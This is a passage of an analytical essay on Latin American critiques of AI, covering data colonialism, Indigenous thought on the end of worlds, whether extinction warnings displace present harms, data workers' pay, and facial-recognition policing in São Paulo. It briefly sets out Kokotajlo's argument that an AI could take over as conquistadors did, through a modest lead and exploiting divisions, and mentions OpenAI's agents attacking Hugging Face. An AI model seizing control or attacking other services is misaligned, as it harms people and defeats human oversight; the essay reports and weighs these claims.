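Faustino and Lippold's *Colonialismo digital* (2023) centres on racism and labour, whereas Couldry and Mejias centre their analysis on data. Deivison Faustino is a Brazilian sociologist and an authority on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who joined Algeria's war of independence. Walter Lippold is a historian. Couldry and Mejias had already devoted a whole part of their 2021 article to race and technology, so the book's blurb exaggerates when it calls the silence about racism in the existing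 literature deafening. But Couldry and Mejias present racism as something that data extraction inherits and extends, while Faustino and Lippold, following Fanon, hold that capitalism, colonialism and racism are inseparable.

They also disagree about what is new. Faustino and Lippold argue that capitalists still get rich from surplus value, the part of workers' output that employers keep, and that analysis should still start with Lenin on monopoly and Kwame Nkrumah on neocolonialism. Mata, in *Colonialismo digital e crítica social da tecnologia*, reads their book as an attack on the habit of describing digital technology as an entirely new world.

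Other Marxists go further. In *Contribuições à crítica da hipótese do colonialismo de dados*, Oliveira is alarmed at how quickly the thesis has spread in Brazil, and argues that Couldry and Mejias confuse data with value and overlook the workers who turn data into value. This is a conference paper by an undergraduate, but the objection is good. Peruvian browsing histories earn nothing until engineers, labellers and electricians have turned them into a product.

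Faustino and Lippold begin with the materials used in hardware, including gold from Indigenous land in Brazil, coltan from the Congo and lithium from Bolivia, and with the poorly paid online workers who prepare the data. They link illegal gold mining and the deaths among the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the northern Amazon, to digital colonialism. The connection is real but weak, since electronics account for well under a tenth of world gold demand.

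Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist and free-software campaigner, describes digital colonialism in his preface to Faustino and Lippold's book as data colonialism combined with a new division of the world into zones of economic exploitation. In *Neocolonialismo ou imperialismo de dados*, he relates these and related terms to dependency theory. His preface also cites a US government commission's estimate that digital trade, including data flows, added between $517 billion and $715 billion to American output in 2011, and he concludes that free data flows are essential to extracting wealth from poorer countries. The estimate cannot support that conclusion, because it measures only an American gain. It does not show how much of the gain depended on data from Brazil or whether Brazil lost anything.

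Fanon also gives the Brazilians Faustino and Lippold a precedent for taking over the colonizer's tools. By Fanon's account, Algerians had shunned the radio as the voice of the French, but bought every available set within weeks when the independence movement started broadcasting in 1956. Faustino and Lippold want hacker clubs, laboratories in poor neighbourhoods and cooperatively owned platforms. People with this programme can attack the AI industry fiercely without wanting less AI. The two have debated their ideas with the technology group of the MTST, Brazil's homeless workers' movement. (The interviewer in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 6* (2026) met Faustino at the launch of a book by the movement.)

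### Peoples whose world has already ended

Faustino and Lippold (2023), in *Que humano é esse das humanidades digitais*, ask which human the "digital humanities" refer to. One could ask the signatories of the extinction statement the same question. Brazilian writers on the end of the world have raised it most forcefully, mostly in relation to climate change and mining.

In *The Ends of the World*, published in Portuguese in 2014, the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro write that for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas the world ended five centuries ago. They cite estimates that about 95% of the population died in the century and a half after the conquest began. Such estimates vary widely because nobody had counted the population before it. A world, in their sense, includes the land, animals, spirits and language that make a way of life possible,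 so a people can survive the end of its world. The survivors' descendants have since lived in a world that others made, and Danowski and Viveiros de Castro think that people who now fear losing their own world could learn from them. Mejias (2019) makes a similar point about data in *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, suggesting that even privileged people can learn from those who have resisted colonialism for centuries.

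Ailton Krenak comes from one of these peoples, the Krenak of the Doce River valley in south-eastern Brazil. In 2015 a mining company's dam burst and filled the river, which the Krenak regard as a grandfather, with toxic sludge. In *Ideas to Postpone the End of the World* (2019) he recalled that Indigenous people had been resisting for 500 years, and said he was worried about how white people would manage to escape. He also distrusts the word "humanity". He argues that Europeans colonized others in the name of an enlightened humanity, and that this humanity is still a club that excludes people who hold on to their rivers and forests.

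These writers weaken the claim that AI extinction would be unprecedented more than the claim that it would be universal. Extinction would be new for humanity as a whole, but both parts of the definition of existential risk have precedents for single peoples. Some peoples of the Americas disappeared entirely, and others survived but lost the power to shape their own future. The extinction statement compares AI risk to pandemics, and smallpox killed many of these people.

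The "universal" half of the claim is easier to defend, because extinction kills everyone by definition. But a catastrophe that killed one person in ten would fall mostly on people with the worst hospitals and the least say over ports and borders. The burden of preventing one could be just as uneven, and appealing to "humanity" does little to settle who should bear it.

Applications of this thought to AI are scattered. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro described believers in the Singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, as people who dream of a humanity that no longer needs a world. In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'* (2020), Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, two scholars based in Canada, extended the criticism to Northern writing about human extinction, arguing that it often confuses the end of white, Western ways of life with the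 end of everything.

In *AI and Latin America*, Chaar López and Gómez-Cruz, who teach at the University of Texas at Austin, criticize the language of AI safety without discussing extinction. They write about "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act on human values and intentions, and ask who or what is being aligned, and on whose terms. They point out that treating people as sources of economic value is a human value too. Their question is worth putting to any company that claims to have aligned its chatbot with humanity. They also say that people who talk about alignment avoid asking whether anyone should develop AI at all. This criticism fits the definitions they quote from IBM and a Stanford institute, but not the organisers of the pause letter, who later campaigned for a moratorium on superintelligence.

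### Copies, violence and survivors

The plainest difference between data and land is that data can be copied while the owner keeps the original. Google made a similar argument in January 2019, a day after it was fined over privacy, when it announced that data was more like sunlight than oil. Couldry and Mejias replied that the idea of an inexhaustible resource without an owner is an illusion, and one that conveniently ignores privacy. Their criticism of Google is fair, but it does not really answer the point about copying.

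Couldry and Mejias give a better answer earlier in the same article. They argue that constant monitoring intrudes on the "space of the self", the minimum of integrity a person needs to be distinct from others. On this view, the father in Guadalajara keeps all his messages but loses some control over what strangers can learn about him and do to him.

Silveira concedes in his preface that anyone can reproduce data millions of times. He adds that using it takes enormous machines, that almost half of the world's data centres are in North America, and that the big companies do not share what they collect with one another. These points establish a loss of privacy and a concentration of power, but not dispossession of the kind a family suffers when soldiers take its farm.

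The other obvious difference is the lack of physical violence. The Argentine scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord objected that platforms do not spread by brutal force, and preferred the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonial rulers also worked through law and science, and that the core of colonialism was a claim by a few people to the world's resources, whatever the method. This reply defends the word "colonialism" by broadening it. If conquest, settlement and a ruling state are all optional, a great many unequal relations since 1500 would qualify as colonial.

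Other critics have noticed the same looseness. *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* rejects the thesis's idea of colonialism because it is essentialist, reducing a varied history to one fixed core, and uses China as the main test case. Brevini, Fubara-Manuel and colleagues (2024), in *Critiques of Data Colonialism*, disagree among themselves, but some want scholars to study colonization as a tangible system of oppression that existed before the platforms. *Against decolonial reductionism*, which traces the Latin American sources of this research, warns against careless appeals to decolonial ideas. Faustino and Lippold's account does include physical violence, for example on Yanomami land, but that violence surrounds mining and does not strengthen the case for calling the data itself colonial.

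One objection to this writing about the ends of the world is that one catastrophe, however terrible, does not show that another is unlikely. The Brazilian writers do not claim that it does. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro accept climate scientists' forecasts and fear the worst, and Krenak writes of postponing an end that he thinks is coming. They also discuss Davi Kopenawa, a Yanomami shaman, who warns in *The Falling Sky* that if the miners' epidemics kill the last shamans, the sky will fall on everyone, including white people. Readers make that mistake when they quote these writers to dismiss a warning.

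Their experience is also of limited use for thinking about extinction. Krenak can tell others how to live after the end of a world because his people are still here, but if humanity died out, nobody would be left to give or take that advice. Many safety researchers put extinction in a category of its own for this reason, and nothing in the decolonial literature refutes them on that point.

Some people in AI safety have used the conquest as evidence for their case. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the American forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that small bands of Europeans subdued large societies with a fairly modest lead in technology and a talent for exploiting local divisions, so an AI system might not need overwhelming superiority to do the same. A decolonial reader may well dislike seeing the fall of Tenochtitlan used as evidence about somebody else's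 problem. Still, Kokotajlo takes the precedent more seriously than people who call the danger unprecedented. How much it should raise anyone's estimate of the risk depends on how closely an AI system resembles Cortés, a question Quijano's theory does not help answer.

### Who has to prove what

The theory is more useful for deciding who owes whom an explanation. Europeans repeatedly justified conquest by appealing to progress, salvation or the good of humanity. People who now ask for far-reaching powers on humanity's behalf should therefore explain who will hold those powers, who will give something up, and whom they consulted. A Bolivian delegate could reasonably refuse to endorse a limit on AI until its American sponsors had explained these things, even if she thought the danger was real.

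Given the same history, the companies should bear the burden of proof. If a few people in San Francisco want to build something they themselves say might endanger everyone, a Krenak elder has as good a claim as any US senator to see evidence that it is safe. Couldry and Mejias's doubts about consent apply here too, since clicking "accept" on a chatbot's terms of service does not authorize its maker to run such a risk. Many advocates of frontier safety would reach the same conclusions without drawing on Quijano's work.

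Quijano's theory, like dependency theory, does not help estimate probabilities. Two readers could accept everything he wrote, yet one could put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 1% and the other at 30%.

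## Does talk of catastrophe push present harms aside?

The displacement charge is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. The charge concerns what such talk does now, so people can accept or reject it whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 30%, and researchers can test it, at least in part.

### The charge in Latin American writing

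Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru made an early version of this argument in October 2022, five months before the pause letter. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the idea of superintelligent machines with a will of their own "distracts us from the real risks to human lives". Miceli is an Argentine sociologist who has worked with data annotators in Argentina, Bulgaria and Syria, Williams is a former Amazon driver, and Gebru formerly co-led Google's research team on ethical AI. They argued that talk of sentient machines keeps the public from holding companies to account for exploiting low-paid workers, and that this benefits the companies because workers with more power would slow them down. DataGénero, an Argentine group that works on data and gender, republished the essay.

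Their target was broader than the extinction warnings. Their examples were *The Terminator* and a Google engineer who claimed that a chatbot was sentient. In a 2023 essay for the Social Science Research Council, Williams and Miceli complained equally about people who predict an inevitable crisis and people who hail AI as a Messiah. Both groups, they thought, overlook the human decisions behind every harm. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, object to the story of self-sufficient AI for much the same reason, since it leaves out the moderators, annotators and fact-checkers. (Heteromation means making money from cheap human labour through computer networks.)

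Other authors make a weaker claim about what matters most. In SSIR Brasil (2025), the Brazilian scholar Dora Kaufman writes that the "real challenge" lies well beyond apocalyptic threats, in how systems that neither reason nor understand affect democracies and public life. In the same issue, Nina da Hora writes about algorithms that reproduce racial inequality. Ricaurte says in El Cronista's *Experta de la Universidad de Harvard advierte sobre el colonialismo digital* that AI automates inequality and systemic violence. A person can hold these views without believing that warnings of catastrophe make anything worse, so evidence about whether the warnings distract from present harms does not affect these judgements.

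### The people who label the data

Miceli's version depends on facts about data work, which few users of AI ever see. Data workers prepare the examples from which a model learns, for instance by marking the eyes and nose in thousands of photographs. They also check the model's answers, and sometimes they secretly do a task that the customer thinks the software is doing. For *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires and interviews from 220 of these workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. They found widespread hardship among well-educated people, though it varied by country.

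Venezuela became a major supplier of platform labor when its economy collapsed and people needed dollars. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) cites an estimate that by mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with platforms such as Spare5 and Hive Micro, where they made up 75% of the workforce. Posada's *Platform Extractivism* (2026) treats such platforms as a product of coloniality.

One of these workers, Oskarina Fuentes, moved to Colombia in 2019. According to *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, she competes with thousands of others on the platform Appen for tasks that pay 5 to 25 cents each. The Pulitzer Center reports that opaque algorithms determine when she works and how much she earns. Miceli told GenderIT that workers in this position cannot appeal, whereas an employee can at least tell a boss that something seems unfair. Fuentes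 also says in *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025) that "every year, there have been fewer tasks."

Low pay and disappearing work are separate problems. Appen could pay Fuentes more without any change in the technology. But if better models now do tasks she used to do, she is losing income because of the same progress that alarms safety researchers. A pause in training might protect her remaining work, or it might reduce it further, since developers buy labels to train models.

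Content moderation is also part of this trade. The France-based sociologist Antonio Casilli explains in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* that workers flag violent or illegal material so that models will not reproduce it. The broadcast includes Faustine Makira, a Kenyan who reviewed such material and developed nightmares, anxiety and depression. Venezuelans have moderated violent content too. Some of a chatbot's most basic protections therefore depend on badly paid people viewing material that can harm them, and a serious safety agenda would include their working conditions.

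However, the timing weakens the displacement charge. Tubaro and colleagues gathered their Argentine and Venezuelan data in 2021 and 2022, when Venezuelans had already been doing this work for years. The pause letter and the extinction statement came later, so they cannot have caused the neglect. They may have prolonged it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

The charge combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that people who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms. The second is that governments and funders shift money and legislation towards future risks. The third is that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them.

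### What headlines do to readers

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

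Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, all about either the existential threats, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

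Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. An adjusted value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
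| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
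| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. In February they also increased concern about immediate harm rather than displacing it, but this effect was weaker in June. In June, participants across all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. It fits the displacement charge, because people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less. But the drop narrowly misses significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one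 is possible. The article's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

These findings may not apply to Latin America, because nobody in the experiments lived there. Participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, all of which an American reader might personally suffer. The pay of a Venezuelan annotator doesn't affect that reader directly, and may be easier to forget. Showing people five headlines in one survey is also a poor test of how three years of news coverage affects them.

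The rating scales also don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give extinction and bias an 8 each, but an editor in Bogotá has to decide which one goes on the front page. To get closer to what the critics have in mind, an experiment in Recife could have some readers first read about superintelligence, then ask all of them to divide a fixed sum between checking police cameras for false matches and testing frontier models.

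No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, and related studies address other questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on how large the existential risk is and what priority it deserves, but did not measure displacement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The team works for organizations that want to mobilize the public, so it has a stake in finding a message that works. If the finding is right, talk of extinction competes rather weakly for public concern.

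Hoes claims less than some who cite her. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence that such discussion does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

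### Money, laws and agendas

A ministry's priorities can shift even if public opinion does not. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale, then doctoral students in Edinburgh and Leiden, argue that an agenda set largely in the North determines which problems researchers study with limited funds. They say that sudden, technological dangers attract more interest than the slow damage done by mining, lost jobs and electronic waste. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* goes further, claiming that the existential framing brings more capital into the digital economy, "with colonial injustices as collaterals". Neither paper supports the claim about money with figures.

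The most careful reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reconstruct the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
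- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet.

The other premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than the warnings. They also argue that executives were already powerful before their warnings of extinction drew attention. On legislation, they point to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported".

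Some of this evidence is out of date. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that September Newsom signed a narrower law on frontier models. The revocation gives little support to the critics' argument, however, because the order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Revoking it set back efforts to address both present harms and catastrophic risks, and the cause was hostility to regulation rather than fear of extinction.

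Grants show a similar pattern. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the DAIR Institute, where Miceli and Gebru work, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, a larger yearly amount. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

But totals can mislead, because almost every AI-related budget has grown since 2022. Suppose a group of foundations spends $10 million on AI, including $8 million on present harms, and five years later spends $30 million, including $12 million on present harms. A defender of the warnings would cite the 50% rise in funding for present harms, and a critic would cite the fall in its share from 80% to 40%. Neither figure shows how the foundations would have spent their money if nobody had mentioned extinction.

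The agendas visible in Latin America are still mostly about the present. The digital-rights organization Derechos Digitales (2026) responded to a consultation on which public bodies use AI in decisions that affect human rights, such as choosing who receives benefits or classifying risk in the penal system. Access Now's *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* recommends human-rights impact studies, transparency, data protection and liability rules.

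Northern money supports this work too. Canada's International Development Research Centre helped pay for Derechos Digitales' *Inteligência artificial, direitos humanos e justiça social* (2024). Luminate, a foundation, co-organized a forum on AI and democracy in Buenos Aires. It drew more than 200 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, according to La Nación's *IA y derechos humanos América Latina necesita actuar ahora* (2024). These examples show that funders have not abandoned present harms, though foreign donors also fund the region's few catastrophic-risk groups. Nobody seems to have added up the grants for the region. Someone could sort the grants and legislative hearings by subject and compare those from before and after March 2023.

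### Can the two concerns share a budget?

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Ashby thinks governments can and should address both kinds of risk, and wants the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement to take up the subject because richer countries dominate the existing meetings. On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the more general claim in its title. That claim has some merit, since an outside auditor with access to a company's models can look for racial bias as well as for help with pathogens, and a rule that makes developers liable for damage covers both kinds of harm.

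Critics say it does, because staff, budgets and meeting time are limited. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 held four round tables on risks, and only one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing it to that of climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution because warming is a global problem. The comparison is reasonable for policing, since Brazil can regulate its own police, but it fails for data work, which companies buy and sell across at least 75 countries. No single government can do much about wages if the client can move the task elsewhere overnight, so data workers' low pay is a present harm that belongs on the agenda of an international meeting.

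Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. A developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning its training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. A small foreign ministry faces a similar trade-off with its staff. If it sends its only two officials who understand AI to talks on frontier models, it has nobody left to negotiate about annotators.

Rejecting the extinction agenda would not automatically help those annotators, either. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The near-term security risks it listed were cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, and did not include the pay of annotators like Fuentes.

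### Who gains from the warnings

Anyone who says that a product could end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful. *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us*, a summary published by Mexico's national university, UNAM, reports that Altman thought in 2015 that AI would lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to the summary, he has since presented AI as both an existential risk and a source of economic power. Rohe's *Superinteligência artificial e o futuro da humanidade* reports that the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis considers AI one of humanity's greatest hoaxes, sold on promises the industry cannot keep. If he were right, the warnings would be advertising for something that does not work, but that is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

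Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Whether a company gains from warnings depends largely on the regulation that follows. Costly tests may favour OpenAI over small newcomers, but strict liability would hurt it a great deal. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay, which suggests that caution may not drive investors away, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Some people who issue warnings have also given something up, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company.

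The claim that talk of catastrophe pushes present harms aside also has corporate supporters. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, criticized the focus on existential risk around the 2023 summit. Both companies had reason to dislike strict rules for advanced models, so if self-interest discredits Altman's warnings, it also discredits Clegg's doubts. Activists in Buenos Aires who repeat the claim should know that it was useful to Meta.

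Companies can also hide present harms more directly, through nondisclosure agreements. Makira says she signed one and believes she would go to jail for more than ten years if she named the companies she worked for. Casilli thinks these agreements protect trade secrets but also conceal the workers and stop them from organizing. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements prevented staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A law that made nondisclosure clauses unenforceable when someone reports a danger or an abuse would protect both a moderator in Medellín and a safety researcher in San Francisco.

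## Facial recognition and policing in Brazil

Brazilian critics of the extinction warnings can point to a harm already occurring in their own country, where police use facial recognition to compare people in the street with photographs of fugitives and sometimes detain the wrong person. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports that researchers have found such projects in every state. Good evidence shows that the cameras lead to wrongful stops. The evidence that they misidentify Black Brazilians more often is much weaker than the headlines suggest, mainly because the authorities do not publish the figures that would settle the question.

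### From a face to a police station

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who pass a camera with a watchlist, a database of photographs of people the police want to find. The software detects a face in the video and turns it into data. *Reconhecimento facial e justiça racial* (de Paula, 2024) describes the classic method, which measures the distances between points on the face. Newer systems mostly learn which features to compare. Both methods produce a score for how similar the face is to each photograph on the list.

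The police choose a threshold, and any similarity score above it sets off an alert. If they raise the threshold, they flag fewer innocent people but miss more fugitives. The chance that a match is correct depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd as well as on the score, so a similarity of 92% does not mean a 92% chance that the camera has found the right person.

Al Sur's *Reconhecimento facial na América Latina* explains that facial recognition appeals to the police because it needs no physical contact and the people under surveillance may not know it is being used, although it is less precise than fingerprinting or iris scanning.

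The region's largest system is Smart Sampa, run by the city of São Paulo. *Relatório de Transparência*, the city government's first report on the programme, describes the procedure. After an alert, an operator from the municipal guard checks that the arrest warrant is still active, compares the two faces and watches the video. If everything fits, guards go out in a patrol car to check the match in person. They take the person to a police station if they confirm the match or if they cannot safely complete the identification. Someone not carrying an identity card may therefore have to go to the station to prove who they are.

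### Nine right, a hundred wrong

A facial recognition system that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alerts. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are wanted. If the software detects 90% of wanted people and has a false-match rate of 0.1% (one innocent person in a thousand), it produces nine true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are right.

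Now split the crowd into two equal groups with five wanted people each, and triple the false-match rate for one group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people scanned | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| False-match rate | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| False alerts | 50 | 150 |
| True alerts, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 3% |

Group B makes up half the crowd but three-quarters of the innocent people flagged. If operators catch nine out of ten false alerts in both groups, they still send patrol cars after 20 innocent people, 15 of them from group B. At the station the police release those 20 and keep the people who are wanted, half from each group, so a researcher who counted only arrests would find no disparity.

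The proportions were similar at a street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, in 2019. According to Brasil de Fato, the system captured more than 1.3 million faces and issued 903 alerts, which led police to serve 18 warrants and arrest 15 people. More than 96% of the alerts led to neither. The city has about 600,000 residents, so the system probably counted many people several times. Some of the alerts that police did not act on may have been correct, if the person disappeared into the crowd before police arrived.

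### Thirty-eight people

The best-known Brazilian figure on race in facial recognition arrests comes from the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that monitors policing. The network counted 151 such arrests between March and October 2019 in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. Brasil de Fato, which dates the study from June to October, reports that about 90% of the people arrested were Black. But *Under growing criticism facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*, in The Rio Times, reports that the network had information on race, or pictures of the person, in only 42 cases. The exact figure, 90.5%, therefore refers to 38 of those 42 people.

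The race of the other 109 is unknown, so the Black share of all 151 could be anywhere from 25%, if none of them were Black, to 97%, if all of them were. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but the count is too incomplete to establish this.

More than half of the arrests were in Bahia, where about four-fifths of people describe themselves as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown). Such studies usually count both groups as "Black". If the police in each state had arrested a random cross-section of residents, roughly two-thirds of the 151 would have been Black, going by the 2022 census. A share of 90% would still be well above that.

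The Rio Times also describes all 151 people as arrested "without reason", which the count does not show. Brasil de Fato describes most of them as small-time drug dealers. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates the Center for Security and Citizenship Studies (CESeC), a research centre in Rio, later reported 184 arrests for 2019 and 509 for 2019 to 2022. He said more than 90% of the 2019 arrests were of Black people. He told Rápido no Ar that the real number of arrests was much larger than his team could trace.

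### Eighty-seven million potential subjects

CESeC's project O Panóptico keeps a database of facial-recognition schemes, with public spending and the estimated population under surveillance in each state. In December 2023, *Over 47 mi may be under facial recognition surveillance in Brazil* (Abdala, 2023) reported at least 165 schemes covering 47.6 million people. In April 2025, CESeC and federal public defenders counted 376 schemes covering nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). The newest count, from September 2025, is 442 schemes covering 87 million people, which Nunes gave in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation for the Chamber of Deputies.

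These people are "potentially" under surveillance because the researchers count the whole population of places that use the technology, including residents who never pass a camera. Part of the growth may also come from better searching by the researchers.

CESeC and the defenders put public investment at no less than R$160 million, which is certainly too low. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, which comments on the country's AI bill, gives R$600 million for Bahia alone since 2019.

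### São Paulo's own figures

The most detailed official data come from São Paulo's Smart Sampa program. The city government's first report covers November 2024 to May 2025, and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the next six months.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 90% | 92% |
| Faces on the watchlist | about 80,000 | 172,000 |
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
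| Arrested on a warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Released at the station: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| Released at the station: error in the records | 6 | 5 |
| Released at the station: face mismatch | 23 | 36 |

According to the city, facial-recognition errors led to no arrests in either period. That claim holds only if "arrest" means formal detention by the police, which excludes the 59 people whom guards took to a station because the system had misidentified them. Malay Mail's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, mentions an 80-year-old pensioner who spent hours in custody because the system had confused him with a rapist. Swissinfo's version, *São Paulo tem seu 'Big Brother' com IA que prende criminosos*, gives the overall error rate, just over 8%, as a share of everyone taken to a station.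 Outdated warrants caused most of those errors.

The share of stops that ended in a face mismatch rose from 1.8% to 2.7% after the city raised the threshold. The city attributes the increase to its larger watchlist. This is plausible because the software compares each passer-by with every photograph on the list, so doubling the list roughly doubles the chance of an accidental match.

Even 2.7% is not the software's error rate, because operators reject some alerts before a patrol car leaves. The second report doesn't include the number of alerts, the number of faces scanned, or the number of fugitives the system missed.

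In the second period, the city recorded no race for 49% of those arrested. Of the rest, 58% were Black or brown, compared with a little over 40% of the city's residents. Race is also missing for 27 of the 36 people released after a face mismatch. The city takes data on race from the arrest warrant. If it did so in these cases too, the other nine entries describe the fugitives rather than the people guards mistook for them.

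### Sousa with an s

Ailton Alves de Sousa, 41, works in a personnel department and lives in Heliópolis, a poor district in the south of São Paulo. He says he has never been to Brazil's Centre-West, according to Estado de Minas' *Homem é detido por engano quatro vezes após alerta de câmeras* ("Man detained by mistake four times after camera alert", 2026). A man wanted for a murder in Mato Grosso, a state in that region, has almost the same name, spelled Souza, but is a different age and has different parents.

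The police first confused them in 2020, but recognised the mistake and let Sousa go. In September 2025 officers took him from his home to the 26th police station. In October they stopped him in neighbouring São Caetano do Sul and took him to the same station. iG's *PMs perseguem inocente após falso reconhecimento do Smart Sampa* (2026) adds that officers have also approached him in a cinema and while he was working at a road race.

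In March 2026, officers detained Sousa at an urgent-care clinic, where he was with his mother, who was on a drip. They put him in a room for detainees while they checked his details, and released him at the end of the day. At around half past two the next morning, about three police cars pulled up near his house. Sousa says officers shouted his name and shook the gate. He called his lawyer, and the police drove off when the lawyer's car turned into the street. Sousa says that when he and his lawyer went to file a complaint, the station chief told them the officers had probably meant to frame him or do something worse.

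According to Sousa, the police had no photograph of the fugitive, Souza, so Sousa's own picture ended up on Souza's record. Every time Sousa passed a camera, the software correctly matched his face to the one on file, so more accurate software would only have found him more reliably.

The city told reporters that Smart Sampa had not failed and that officers had only taken him in "for verification". It also said the city was not responsible for errors in other authorities' databases. The state security department said it had removed his data and photograph. The lawyer said the courts had corrected two of the three warrants he knew of, and one was still active.

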